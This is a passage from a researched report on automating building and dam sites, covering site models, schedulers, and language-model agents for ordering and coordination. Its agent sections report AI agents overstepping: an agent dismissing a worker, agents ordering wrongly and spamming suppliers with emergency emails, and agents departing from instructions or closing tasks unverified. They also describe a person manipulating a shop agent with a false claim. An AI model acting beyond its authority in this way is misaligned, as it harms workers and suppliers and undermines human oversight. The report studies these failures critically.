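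All of those paths stayed out of the hard zones, compared with only 53.7 percent without the schedules. The planner treats a hard zone as a wall, so the perfect score follows from the design. The test also compared paths and zones on the same map, so it could not detect a misplaced map. The floor plans were typically 13.5 to 38.6 cm out of line with the robot's maps, so a contractor should widen each zone by at least the alignment error.

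The safety check caught all four hazardous zones that the researchers had deliberately labelled soft, and left four harmless ones alone. This was only eight cases, and the notes described each hazard accurately. If whoever mislabels a zone also leaves out the note, the language model has no information to correct the label with. In 12 live runs, two robots reached their destinations or correctly stayed put, but Ali Pour and colleagues present these runs as demonstrations.

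### Detecting finished work

Software detects progress by checking each element of the design model against the scan. Stührenberg and colleagues divide the surface of a wall or column into small cubes and count the share that contain scan points. This share makes up 70 percent of a confidence score, and the rest depends on how close the points are to the model and how evenly they are spread. An element that scores above 0.5 counts as built.

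A low score may mean the element is missing or that something hid it. To tell which, the software draws lines from the empty cubes to the places the scanner passed through. If enough of the surface had a clear line of sight, the scanner should have recorded it, so the software classes the element as delayed. If scaffolding or stacked material blocked the view, it classes the element as unscanned. For scores between 0.35 and 0.5, it assumes the element is built unless more than 40 percent of its surface was visible but empty.

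The test used handheld scanner recordings made over four and a half months on one floor of an active site. Stührenberg and colleagues added to the model 13 walls and 10 columns that did not exist on the site, then counted how many the software reported as delayed. In *T-ConSG*, Chen and Cho (2026) used the same recordings to measure how much of the area occupied by fixed objects their own mapping system recovered.

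| Recording | Missing elements found (Stührenberg and colleagues) | False alarms | Area of fixed objects recovered (Chen and Cho) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23 of 23 | 1 | 92.9% |
| 3 | 19 of 23 | 1 | 82.7% |
| 4 | 22 of 23 | 0 | 93.5% |
| 5 | 13 of 23 | 1 | 76.8% |

Both systems did worst on the last recording and second worst on the third. Stührenberg and colleagues attribute the result on the last recording to hidden surfaces, and Chen and Cho suggest differences in what the scanner covered. The scanner's route may therefore matter as much as the choice of software.

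The test conditions were also fairly easy. The design model came from a laser scan of the building at the time of the second recording, so it probably matched the site better than the designers' own model would have. The added elements were completely absent from the site, whereas real delays often leave a wall half built. The software has no class for a half-built wall, so it has to label it built, delayed or unscanned. Temporary items can also cause errors. A stack of boards where a column should be raises the column's score, and a column still in its formwork occupies nearly the same space as a finished one.

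Language-model agents can now build a three-dimensional model from a scan without starting from a design model. In *From Point Clouds to Engineering Models* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 took 41 minutes to model a building interior with 508 components. The result lay within 5 cm of 92.2 percent of the scan points, but scored only 27.8 percent on a measure of how much each type of component overlapped with the correct answer. The agent missed a closed door because it had searched for doors as open gaps. A robot could use that model to avoid walls reasonably well, but could not rely on it to find doors.

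### Updating the model and dating each fact

Chen and Cho's system updates its map when new readings contradict it. It records an installation when something solid appears in a space that was empty, and a removal when a solid object disappears. It waits for several consistent readings before accepting a change, so it does not record a passing worker as an installation. In five simulated trials, it found all ten changes made while the robot was elsewhere, with no false reports. However, it works only in two dimensions and does not identify what has appeared.

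Some important changes to a structural element do not alter its shape. *A Construction-Phase Digital Twin Framework for Quality Assurance and Decision Support* (2026) proposes a record for each element with the times of placement, curing and inspection, and a status such as pending, provisional, released or on hold. Dispatch software could then block a load from being sent onto a slab that looks finished but has not been released.

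*Twinning for Space-Air-Ground-Sea Integrated Networks* (2025) describes the time since the last update as one measure of how current such a model is. On a building site, each fact needs its own time, uncertainty and expiry rather than a single age for the whole model, because a month-old record of a wall may be correct while a two-second-old truck position may be dangerous to rely on. The limits below are illustrative.

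| Fact | Source | Uncertainty to store | When to stop using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of a truck | Satellite receiver | Likely error in metres | After one second without a new reading |
| Ramp is passable | Foreman's inspection | Which vehicles it applies to | After rain, or at the end of the shift |
| Wall is in place | Lidar scan | Share of the surface scanned | After further work or a design change |
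| Route of a pipe | Utility drawing | Not confirmed on site | Before any digging nearby |

Timestamps from different devices are comparable only if the devices' clocks agree, so Akhavian and colleagues recommend synchronising wearable sensors, robots and tablets to one time source. If a truck is travelling at 40 km/h and its clock is wrong by two seconds, the model will place it about 22 m from its true position.

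Delay also lengthens the distance a truck needs to stop. At speed v, with a delay t before the brakes act and a deceleration a, that distance is

v × t + v² ÷ (2a).

A truck travelling at 40 km/h (11.1 m/s) covers 11 m during a one-second delay and about 31 m more while braking at 2 m/s², so it needs 42 m to stop. Another second of delay adds 11 m. If a wet ramp halves the braking, the truck needs 73 m with the original one-second delay. Komatsu's carrier, at its top speed of 10 km/h, would need less than 5 m with a one-second delay and braking at 2 m/s².

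### A turning loop that existed only in the software

WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* (probably from 2015 or 2016, judging by its number) describes a collision at an open-pit mine in Western Australia. Driverless trucks were hauling waste rock on a night shift. A control room operator directed one truck to turn right at an intersection and drive round a loop to line up under an excavator's bucket. The intersection and loop existed in the control system, but nobody had put up signs or marked the intersection on the ground.

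A manned water cart was coming the other way. Its driver did not know the truck's assigned path and tried to swerve when they realised where the truck was going. The truck detected the cart in its path but was travelling at about 40 km/h and could not respond in time to avoid a collision. The driver suffered minor injuries and the truck was badly damaged.

The cart had a display that showed the truck's path, but at the time of the collision the driver was not fully aware of where the truck would go. WorkSafe WA also found that the mine's procedures for planning and assigning roads in the control system were inadequate. The sensors worked, but by the time they detected the cart, the truck was too close to stop.

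These causes imply that no route should go live until the map matches the ground and drivers know about the route. A planner can draw a new route, but the software should keep it closed to traffic while somebody surveys or drives it, puts up the signs and checks that they match the map. The control room then tells every driver in the area and waits for each to confirm, since showing the route on a cab display does not prove that the driver has seen it. An authorised person releases the route only after every driver has confirmed. Closing or moving a route needs the same steps, or drivers will follow signs for a road that the software no longer uses.

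Marked ground and human drivers are not enough on their own to prevent collisions. In WorkSafe WA's *Significant Incident Report No. 214* (2015), supervisors in a light vehicle saw an empty truck leave a single-lane controlled area and assumed they could go in. They skipped the entry procedure and collided with a loaded truck on the way out. Semi-autonomous equipment also poses a danger, not just driverless haul trucks. International Coal News' *Wilpinjong introduces measures after semi-autonomous equipment collision* reports a collision involving such equipment that trapped an excavator driver.

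### Missing information

Lidar and cameras record only surfaces, so buried pipes and cables have to be added to the site model from old drawings or a separate survey. If a pipe is left out, the model shows clear ground there, and the error may go unnoticed until a bucket hits the pipe. Sometimes there are earlier signs, such as warning tape in the trench or a valve cover with no connected pipe in the model. The software should therefore record unsurveyed ground as "unknown", never as "empty", and block digging there until the ground has been checked. A crew can do this by tracing the pipes and cables with detection equipment and exposing them by hand.

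A missing design update is harder to notice because the machine may work accurately from an outdated drawing. If the progress software uses the same old file, it will show everything in the right place. People discover the error when another crew, working from the new drawing, finds that its parts do not fit, or when a scan compared with the new design shows a whole group of elements out by the same amount. If every task carries a revision number, the dispatch software can hold back any job whose number does not match the current design.

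Systems like Komatsu's, which rely on satellite devices, do not show machines without transmitters. A delivery lorry without one may be noticed only after a near miss, or when a lidar detects an object that matches no registered machine. A cheaper check is to compare the vehicles and people recorded at the gate with the devices currently transmitting. If 14 vehicles have entered and only 13 are on the map, the driverless machines should wait until somebody finds the missing vehicle.

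## Planning the shift and directing the fleet by software

An accurate site model shows where the machines and materials are, but a person or a program still has to decide what happens next. Planning software treats this decision as a scheduling problem. Infantes, Jacquet and colleagues (2025) describe the standard form of the problem in *Learning to Solve Resource-Constrained Project Scheduling Problems with Duration Uncertainty*. Every task has a duration and needs a certain amount of each resource, such as one of the site's two rollers. Some tasks cannot start until others have finished. A schedule gives each task a start time, and it is valid if it keeps the tasks in the required order and never uses more of a resource than the site has. The usual objective is to finish the last task as early as possible, though a contractor may prefer to minimise cost. Space can also be treated as a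 resource, such as a crossing with room for one truck.

Dam builders have used computers to plan work for half a century. *ロックフィルダムの盛立てシミュレーションについて*, by 本告, 榎本 and 田中, describes a simulation that helped the Japanese utility Chubu Electric choose the machines for a rockfill dam, part of a power station completed in 1976. People then had to carry out the schedule, whereas newer systems send it straight to the machines.

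### Two trucks, one bulldozer and one roller

Suppose two trucks must bring eight loads to each of two bays. After the last load reaches a bay, a bulldozer spreads the material in 20 minutes and then a roller compacts it. A round trip takes 10 minutes to the near bay and 15 minutes to the far one, so the trucks need 40 minutes for the near bay and 60 for the far one. Rolling takes 10 minutes in the near bay and 60 in the far bay, which lies against a rock face and needs many more passes.

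A dispatcher who wants to get everyone working would start with the near bay, because the trips are shorter and the bulldozer can begin 20 minutes sooner. The table lists times in minutes from the start of the shift.

| | Near bay first | Far bay first |
|---|---|---|
| Trucks finish the first bay | 40 | 60 |
| Bulldozer finishes the first bay | 60 | 80 |
| Roller finishes the first bay | 70 | 140 |
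| Trucks finish the second bay | 100 | 100 |
| Bulldozer finishes the second bay | 120 | 120 |
| Roller finishes the second bay | 180 | 150 |

The trucks and the bulldozer finish at the same time whichever bay comes first, but starting with the near bay delays the whole job by half an hour because the roller cannot begin its longest task until minute 120. Starting with the far bay leaves the roller idle for the first 80 minutes, but it then works without a break.

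Kajima ran a fleet of this size on one strip of Koishiwaragawa Dam in southern Japan, and one machine of each type on a second strip. 田中 (2019) reports in *建設機械の自動化による次世代建設生産システムの開発* that the planning software predicted about five hours for 1,300 m³ of material, and the driverless machines finished in five.

Two bays can be sequenced in only two ways, which a person can compare on paper, but ten can be sequenced in more than 3.6 million, even before anyone decides which truck goes where. Software for a full shift therefore has to find a good plan without trying every possibility.

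### How a genetic algorithm finds a plan

The largest use of Kajima's system, A4CSEL (pronounced "quad accel"), was at Naruse Dam in northern Japan. Heavy snow limits the filling season there to about seven months. The dam's volume is 4.85 million m³, mostly cemented sand and gravel (CSG), a mixture of local stone, cement and water. Trucks haul the CSG, bulldozers spread it in layers and rollers compact each layer.

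Because the work is repetitive, like a factory's, 出石 and 浜本 (2024) adapted a production scheduler from manufacturing in *自動化施工システムA4CSEL®による DXソリューション*. They treat each cycle from loading to rolling as one factory job. The user enters the area to fill, the number of machines and the thickness of each layer. The software scores possible plans on measures such as working time, cost and safety, and uses a genetic algorithm, a method loosely modelled on natural selection, to search for the plan with the best score. For a 12-hour shift with about 30 machines and 1,500 tasks, the search took about ten minutes.

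出石 and 浜本 do not give details of their version. The general method is standard, and 重弘's *遺伝的アルゴリズムに基づく鉄道ダイヤの生成自動化* applies it to railway timetables. On a building site it could work as follows.

1. The software writes each plan as a list of tasks in order of priority, and starts with perhaps a hundred random lists.
2. It turns each list into a schedule. It takes the first task and gives it the earliest time at which the preceding work is complete and the machine and space are free, then does the same for the next task.
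3. It scores every schedule, for example by its finishing time.
4. It picks pairs of lists as "parents", choosing those with better scores more often.
5. It combines each pair into a new list. Joining the first half of A-B-C-D to the second half of D-C-B-A would give A-B-B-A, which does two tasks twice and omits the others. The software can instead keep A-B from one parent and add the missing tasks in the other parent's order, which gives A-B-D-C.
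6. It makes a few random changes, such as swapping two tasks, so that the search does not settle too early on similar plans.
7. It carries the best list over unchanged and repeats the process from step 2 until the time runs out or the scores stop improving.

In the small example, the search would soon discard lists that put the near bay first, because their schedules end at minute 180. In a large problem, the algorithm can miss the best plan, and its result does not show how far it falls short. 出石 and 浜本 describe the planning speed as beyond human ability, but they do not compare the plans with those of an experienced planner, so the ten minutes are evidence only of speed. People still choose the area, the fleet and the layer thickness, which fits Yamauchi and colleagues' view that the system relied heavily on expert planners.

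Obayashi, a rival contractor, reports a similar planning time for a smaller job. It tested its system at Shin-Maruyama Dam in 2023 by building four layers of fill, each 48 m by 42 m and 30 cm thick. *統合管理システムによる盛土工事自動化実証施工* (岡本, 西 and 松崎, 2024) reports that one person produced the plan in about 20 minutes, a task that usually requires discussion between the main contractor, the subcontractor and a foreman. The public client, 国土交通省, adds in *令和２年度 新丸山ダム本体建設第１期工事* that the machines followed the generated plan without stoppages or delays.

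### From the plan to the machines

Before the shift, A4CSEL simulates the plan to check that the machines can carry it out. The dispatch software then releases the tasks one by one, following their order and the limits on which machines may be in an area. It compares each machine's reports with the plan and flags delays and faults. 出石 and 浜本 argue that this comparison is more useful with driverless machines because they take about the same time whenever they repeat a task, whereas human operators' times vary.

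The machines make small corrections themselves. If a truck tips its load slightly off the planned spot, the bulldozer's software recalculates its path from the actual position. These calculations may matter as much as the overall schedule. According to a Kajima paper in 土木学会's *第7回「i-Constructionの推進に関するシンポジウム」発表論文集* (2025), each automated bulldozer spread 254.4 m³ an hour in fiscal 2022, compared with 128.6 m³ for one with a driver. Kajima attributes the difference to plans that need fewer movements, but the paper does not report whether the two groups worked in similar areas or with similar supplies of material.

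Larger deviations are harder to correct. At Koishiwaragawa Dam, 田中 found that when a machine or sensor failed, the team had to stop the automated work, reset it and start again, whereas human operators would have improvised.

### Sending the trucks

Kajima later added driverless trucks at Naruse Dam, which introduced three decisions that depend on events during the shift: where each truck loads, when it may cross another truck's path and which route it takes.

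Three lines, each able to produce 300 m³ an hour, supplied the dam with CSG. *CSG ダムにおける自動ダンプトラックを用いた材料運搬システム* (石川, 高木 and colleagues, 2024) describes how the software uses the amount of material on the conveyor belts and in the hoppers to predict, to the second, when each line can fill a truck. It sends the next truck to the line that will be ready first. On a site with widely spaced loading points, the software would also have to include driving time. If line 1 will be ready in 30 seconds but is 90 seconds away, and line 2 will be ready in 70 seconds and is 60 seconds away, the truck should go to line 2, where loading can begin after 70 seconds instead of 90.

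Loaded and empty trucks can pass each other on most of the route, but their paths cross near the loading and tipping points, and in some places they have to pass a structure in single file. At each of these places, the software lets the first truck to arrive go through and holds the others until it has left. This rule is easy to check, but it can cause the same problem as starting with the near bay, because an empty truck that arrives first will hold up a loaded one even if a bulldozer is idle for lack of material.

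The tipping point moves as the layer grows, so the software plans a new route for each trip, avoiding structures such as the lift shaft and areas where other crews are working. The trucks drive forwards to the loading point and then reverse for up to 600 m to the tipping point. Human drivers would find reversing that far very difficult, but it saves the time and distance needed to turn round.

### Results at Naruse Dam

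Kajima's *CSGダムにおける自動ダンプトラックを用いた材料運搬システム*, an entry for an industry award, reports that the trucks never had to wait for loading during real work. At the peak of automation, three supervisors in a control room in Kanagawa Prefecture, near Tokyo, ran 14 machines continuously for up to 72 hours. In May 2023 the site placed 281,000 m³, a national monthly record for dam building, beating the record it had set the previous October.

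Kajima developed the system, led the construction of the dam and supplied all these figures. The driverless trucks can account for only a small part of the record. 石川 and colleagues report that the trucks ran for a total of three and a half months, and for at most about four hours and 47 loads a day. At 55 tonnes a load, 47 loads come to roughly 1,100 m³, while the site averaged about 9,000 m³ a day in the record month, so human drivers must have hauled most of the material.

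The absence of waiting is also weak evidence that the software directs trucks well. If the 47 loads and the four hours both belong to the busiest day, the trucks took away about 280 m³ an hour, which a single one of the three lines could have supplied. The software may well have sent each truck to the right line, but a site that needed all 900 m³ an hour would be a much harder test.

The site also benefited from a high-capacity mixing plant that Kajima built and from equipment it developed to move the formwork without cranes, which left more room for trucks and bulldozers. None of these papers compares the genetic algorithm's plans with simpler ones on the same dam, so the algorithm's contribution to the record is unknown.

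The project also used fewer automated machines than the 20 to 30 its builders had planned (Kajima, Maeda, Takenaka Civil Engineering Joint Venture, *A4CSEL*). Kajima finished placing CSG in November 2024, and accounts since then still come largely from the project team. Hirokazu Oki, the Kajima engineer who led the 2025 paper, is also the first author of *Construction Record of Naruse Dam, Japan's Largest Trapezoidal CSG Dam* (Oki, Ogura and Ohi, 2026). *Simulation of construction schedule considering the skill level (proficiency) of the workers* (Takami, Hosoo and colleagues) extends Kajima's planning work to include differences in workers' skill, which matter on any site that still has crews.

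### Commercial schedule generators

Most contractors who buy planning software get a tool for scheduling the months ahead, not for directing machines. A prominent example is ALICE, from the American company ALICE Technologies. A planner enters the work, crews, equipment and available space, and the software generates many possible schedules, from which managers choose one. Kajima itself signed up to use ALICE in this way, according to AEC Magazine's *Kajima Group uses AI to optimise construction scheduling*.

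Its main strength is answering "what if" questions. Align, a group of contractors building a viaduct for Britain's HS2 railway, used it to test an existing schedule. BIMplus' *Bouygues McAlpine JV tests HS2 sequencing with AI tool* reports that the questions included what would happen if the piling teams worked on Saturdays and what would happen if there were more of them. ALICE Technologies (2023) says Align found more than four months of savings in the viaduct's finishing work and put them into the schedule.

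Those four months were a change to a plan, made to reduce the risk of delay, and do not show that the viaduct opened four months sooner. The same applies to the more than three months of float, or spare time, that ALICE Technologies' *AI Construction Project Scheduling Software* claims for an HS2 tunnel. *HS2 6-monthly report to Parliament* (2026) estimated that the railway as a whole was about as many years from completion as when construction began in 2020. ALICE dealt with only small parts of the programme, so this is not evidence against it, but it shows how little a better schedule for one structure may affect the final date.

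In 2026 ALICE Technologies formed an alliance with the consultancy McKinsey. Thibault, in *McKinsey, ALICE Technologies partner on generative AI scheduling*, reports that the two firms had already introduced the software to more than 35 clients and shortened schedules by up to 20 percent. The firms supplied these figures, and 20 percent is the best case. The average across all the clients, measured against actual completion dates, would be more useful to a buyer.

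### Schedulers that learn by trial and error

A genetic algorithm starts a new search for each shift. With reinforcement learning, software does most of its computation beforehand. It attempts many practice problems, receives a score for each attempt and gradually learns which choices score well. It can then plan a new shift in seconds.

Infantes and colleagues trained such a scheduler, called Wheatley, for projects with uncertain durations. It receives each task's shortest, longest and most likely duration. Starting with an empty schedule, it repeatedly adds a task whose preceding tasks are already scheduled. Once the schedule is complete, the training program draws a random duration for each task, calculates when the project would finish, and gives earlier finishes a better score. Training took one day, and planning the largest test problems took 20 seconds.

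Infantes and colleagues tested Wheatley on a public library of problems with 30 to 120 tasks, using 100 sets of random durations for each problem. They compared it with simple rules, such as "shortest task first", and with a conventional optimiser that had 60 seconds per problem. With 30 tasks, Wheatley and the optimiser performed about equally well. With 120 tasks arranged in ways not included in Wheatley's training, the optimiser solved none of the problems without a starting schedule and 34 percent with one. The best simple rule produced projects 23 percent longer than Wheatley's.

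Wheatley did less well when compared with the best known solutions to problems with fixed task durations. Its schedules were 4 to 5 percent longer on problems with up to 90 tasks, and 10 to 12 percent longer on problems with 120. Kajima's example, by comparison, had 1,500 tasks. The problems came from an independent library, but Wheatley's developers ran the test, and not on a building site.

It is also unclear whether reinforcement learning works better than genetic algorithms. *DeepFact* (2026), a project that tests the accuracy of AI-written research reports, includes the claim that reinforcement learning is the most promising approach to scheduling in changeable conditions. A human fact-checker marked it "inconclusive" because few studies compared the methods directly and recent reviews still rated genetic algorithms and similar searches among the best. *Large language model and reinforcement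 learning based autonomous construction and progress updates* (2026) points out that training on a real site is seldom an option, since bad attempts would cost money and could injure people. The scheduler therefore has to learn in a simulation, and what it learns there may not work in real conditions such as wet ground.

### How plans go wrong

A scheduler can only account for the constraints in its site model. Suppose the only road to the far bay in the small example crosses the near bay, which is too soft for trucks until the roller has finished there. The 150-minute plan is impossible because the trucks cannot start on the far bay until minute 70, and the job ends at minute 210. Simulating the plan beforehand would not reveal the problem if the simulation used the same site model. A foreman who walked across the bay that morning could spot it at once, so it makes sense to show the plan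 to the people who will work around it.

Storage space is easy to overlook for the same reason. On the HS2 tunnel, the contractor had to store excavated soil until it could go back over the finished roof. Stockpile space was limited, according to ALICE Technologies, so the concrete work and the backfilling had to advance together. A schedule that covered only the concrete might have looked faster but left no room to store the soil.

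The objective can also favour a worse plan. If a contractor judges the small job by the average time at which a bay is finished, doing the near bay first looks better because it lowers the average from 145 minutes to 125, but the whole job ends half an hour later. A manager who reports progress after two hours would make the same choice, since one bay would be complete instead of none. If safety is part of the same score as time and cost, a more dangerous plan can score higher if it saves enough time or money. 出石 and 浜本 do not explain how A4CSEL weighs the three. Exclusion areas, which people may not enter while driverless machines work there, should be fixed limits, like the strength that concrete must reach before its supports come out.

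Uncertain durations make plans too optimistic even if every estimate is right on average. Suppose a bulldozer has to wait for two trucks to finish their loads, and each truck takes either 50 or 70 minutes with equal probability. Each truck averages 60 minutes, but both finish in 50 only a quarter of the time, so the bulldozer waits 65 minutes on average. With seven trucks, it waits almost 70. A planner can allow for this by testing each plan against many random durations, as Wheatley's training does, or by leaving spare time before tasks that depend on several machines.

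Another response is to replan whenever something changes, but Infantes and colleagues warn that this can produce unstable schedules. A driverless truck loses nothing if its destination changes every minute, but a crew that has set up in one bay loses half an hour by moving to another, and a concrete supplier cannot call back a load that is already on the road. The contractor can therefore let the software reroute machines continuously but revise the plan for people less often. Obayashi's system works partly this way, replanning the remaining work after each set of results comes in.

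The software can also count the disruption as added delay. If each changed booking counts as five minutes, a new plan that saves ten minutes but moves four bookings is worse than the old one. The software can apply this rule only if it has a record of what people have already arranged around the old plan, and many of those arrangements exist only in phone calls and emails.

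## Using language-model agents to schedule, order and coordinate

A language-model agent can read a supplier's email, which ordinary scheduling software cannot. It can also fill in an order form or write to a crew. This makes agents attractive to contractors, because news that upsets a plan often arrives as a message rather than as a figure in a database. Whether an agent should act on that news without a check depends on what the action can affect.

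### A late steel delivery

Suppose a fabricator is due to deliver twelve steel beams at 7 a.m. on Thursday. On Tuesday it emails to say that only eight are ready and the full load will come on Friday. The crane and the steel crew together cost $6,000 a day. An agent that monitors the site's inbox reads the message and takes the following steps.

| Step | What the agent reads | What it may write | What an error would reach |
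|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the delay | The email and the purchase order | A warning on the delivery record, marked "unconfirmed" | Every later step |
| Read the plans | The schedule, crane bookings and stock on site | Nothing | The comparison of options |
| Compare options | Costs and the required order of tasks | A draft plan | The person who approves the plan |
| Change the order | The approved plan and the supplier's terms | A request to the supplier, up to a set cost | The supplier's lorries and the contractor's bill |
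| Tell the crews | The approved plan and the contact list | Messages to named foremen | Everyone who rearranges work around the message |

The agent finds three options. Waiting until Friday wastes $6,000 of crane and crew time. Swapping Thursday's work with Friday's costs $500 in rebooking; the stair units the crane is due to lift on Friday are already on site. Asking the fabricator to send eight beams on Thursday and four on Friday costs $900 for a second lorry and perhaps $1,500 in lost crane time, or $2,400 in all.

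The stairs rest on the late beams, so the swap won't work, although it looks cheapest. If the schedule records that link, ordinary software will reject the swap. If it doesn't, the crew may find out on Thursday with a stair unit hanging from the crane, and the site will lose the day as well as the $500. Splitting the load may leave the frame unstable overnight, with eight beams in place and four missing, so the engineer responsible for the steelwork has to agree to the new sequence before the agent contacts the fabricator.

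The job needs a language model mainly to read the email and write the messages. Mistakes in reading the email spread furthest. If the fabricator has two orders open and the agent matches the email to the wrong one, it can carry out every later step correctly and still disrupt a delivery the email wasn't about.

### Tests of scheduling and procurement

Most published tests cover one part of this chain, and many used models that newer ones have since replaced. *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling* (2026) tested language models on a factory scheduling problem. The models wrote scripts describing the problem, and a conventional solver looked for the best schedule. Only 58 of the 162 scripts reached the reference schedule as first written. Coding errors stopped 38 of the 54 scripts from a language model alone, 29 of 54 from a single agent with tools, and 14 of 54 from a team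 of agents.

The researchers then corrected the coding errors but left each script's description of the problem unchanged. That raised the number of correct scripts to 121, but seven others now produced valid schedules that were worse than the reference, which none had done before. A valid schedule that wastes half a day of crane time looks like any other, so an agent that repairs its own code until it runs could replace an obvious crash with an error that people miss.

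Language-model agents for construction are mostly at the demonstration stage. *Integrating LLMs and Digital Twins for Adaptive Multi-Robot Task Allocation in Construction* (2025) uses a language model to turn a written schedule into a structured list of tasks, durations and dependencies that other software can use to assign robots. *Hybrid LLM-based Intelligent Framework for Robot Task Scheduling* (2026) describes a system that lets workers give instructions in ordinary language, and presents it as an addition to existing scheduling tools, not a replacement.

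Procurement also involves checking that a supplier is offering the right product. Before making the beams, the fabricator sends a package of drawings and product data, called a submittal, for approval. Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues (2026), in *AEC-Bench*, gave agents 36 submittals to compare with the specifications and drawings. They tested two OpenAI and two Anthropic models, each with and without document tools from Nomic, the company where most of the researchers work. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Nomic's tools, scored 23.1 out of 100, and the other seven scored 19 or less. The agents tended to report problems that did not exist, which on a site would delay steel that should have been approved.

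The same agents were much better at finding documents. With the added tools, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 located the right drawing every time. When Mankodiya and colleagues planted wrong labels on drawings, the agents scored almost 100 percent where the text alone revealed the error and 5 percent where they had to follow a line to the part it pointed to. Each agent had only one attempt per task, and engineers may disagree on the judgements involved in submittal review. All four models are now out of date, so the scores are a poor guide to current models.

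*CFAgentBench* (Srivastava, 2026) simulates an American contractor's accounting, project management, email and banking software, and includes 40 tasks such as matching invoices to jobs. Srivastava repeated each task five times. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of attempts that succeeded and the second is the share of tasks the model completed correctly all five times.

| Area | Tasks | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen2.5-72B |
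|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll | 6 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Billing | 6 | 37% / 0% | 90% / 67% | 87% / 50% |
| Invoices and procurement | 6 | 43% / 0% | 3% / 0% | 3% / 0% |
| Work across several systems | 6 | 30% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| All areas | 40 | 67% / 38% | 45% / 30% | 54% / 40% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 completed 38 percent of the tasks five times in a row. If every attempt had an independent 67 percent chance of success, it would have completed only about 14 percent, so its failures were concentrated in particular tasks. A contractor could use repeated trials to find the jobs that an agent does reliably. A single successful demonstration would not be enough, especially for procurement, where no model completed any task all five times. A job is also not safe to delegate just because people find it quick. Deciding whether to withhold payment over a firm's insurance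 certificate takes a person under five minutes, but those tasks were among the ones that no model completed all five times.

These are older open-weight models, and Srivastava leaves open whether stronger proprietary models would do better. The marking scheme will stay useful longer than the scores. It lists the changes an agent should make and those it must not make, so an agent that reschedules the beams correctly but also cancels the stairs would fail. An agent also fails if it makes a payment instead of preparing it for approval, even if the payment is correct. No model made a forbidden payment, but this is weak evidence that the models would avoid doing so, because the simulated software could not execute payments.

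### Products on sale

BuildOps (2026), an American company that sells software to commercial contractors, offers the nearest commercial equivalent to the first step of the steel example. One of its agents checks every open job daily for more than 20 causes of stalled work, including parts that have not arrived, and drafts a message to whoever has to act. A person must approve anything that goes to a customer, but this takes only one click.

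Trimble (2026), another construction technology company, has launched a product that reviews several data sources, flags risks to the schedule and helps optimise it. Russo (2026) reports in *Thiago da Costa of Procore* that Procore, a large supplier of project management software, bought Datagrid to add agents to its platform. Announcements like these describe what the products are for, but a buyer would still need figures for missed delays and false alarms on real projects.

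### Agents that ran shops

Trials in shops have given agents more freedom over stock and suppliers, and for longer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, the agent lost money and sold some goods well below cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools, in which weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

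One of the most effective changes was to make the agent follow a procedure. Before quoting for a new product, it had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools. Prices rose and customers waited longer, but the quotes were more realistic. The agent still could not make payments, so a person checked every purchase.

Adding a manager agent helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but the manager approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up all the revenue from a sale. The manager and the shopkeeper used the same underlying model, and Anthropic found that they shared many blind spots. A separate agent that designed and ordered merchandise was more successful, partly because its job did not overlap with the shopkeeper's.

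Andon Labs has since given agents more control. It gave one agent $100,000 and a corporate credit card to run a San Francisco shop with two human employees, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that the agent later dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of the rules it had written itself. By September the shop was losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

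An agent based on Google's Gemini ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a café in Stockholm and repeatedly got the bread order wrong, according to PC Gamer's *Google AI bot put in charge of Swedish coffee shop*. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that it also bought 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. The café still earned 44,000 kronor (about $4,700) in two weeks. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that agents now run real businesses, including their supply chains, without a human decision-maker.

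Ordering mistakes are harder to absorb on a building site than in a café. Surplus gloves can sit in a cupboard for a year without affecting the next bread order. Steel beams are made to measure, block the unloading area if they come early and hold up several firms if they come late. When the café's agent made a mistake, it often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change the order, according to an Andon Labs account quoted by Willison (2026). A fabricator who has already cut the steel can do little with such an email. Willison argues that people should review any action by such an agent that affects outsiders, who never agreed to join the experiment.

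People will try to influence an agent on a building site, as they do in a shop. One Anthropic employee convinced the shopkeeping agent, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the manager agent. Subcontractors have stronger reasons to try. A foreman who writes "the site manager says we can have the crane on Thursday" may be right, mistaken or bluffing, so the agent should look for the site manager's own entry in the bookings before acting.

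### Errors at the hand-off

A contractor may use several agents for a steel delivery, one to read emails, another to revise the schedule and a third to place orders. Samsami, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects*, cites a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues that grouped failures into three classes and found that a substantial share occurred at the hand-off between agents, not within any one of them.

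Specification violation means that an agent departs from its instructions, for example by ordering a replacement beam when it was told only to report the delay. Inter-agent misalignment means that agents fail to coordinate, as when the scheduling agent plans for two deliveries while the ordering agent still expects one. Unverified task termination means that an agent stops without confirming that the job is done. It might send the fabricator a request and close the task before anybody has accepted it.

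Agents can also drop uncertainty as they pass information along. Suppose the fabricator writes "probably Friday". The email agent records "Friday", the scheduling agent reserves the crane for 7 a.m. and the messaging agent tells the crew to be there. Each output follows reasonably from the one before, but none of them shows that the date was uncertain. Samsami points out that each agent may have a competent owner while nobody is in a position to see one agent treat another's error as fact.

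Small error rates also add up. If each of the five steps is right 98 percent of the time and errors are independent, about one case in ten will contain an error. Where an error occurs matters too. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) tested now-outdated models in a simulated supply chain with a retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Failures by agents near the factory end could destabilise the whole chain even if agents nearer the customer responded well.

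Using several agents can still be worthwhile. In the factory scheduling study, the team of agents produced far fewer scripts that crashed than a single agent did. Code can be tested by running it, but a message to a steel crew has no such test unless the contractor adds one.

### Obstacles the agent does not report

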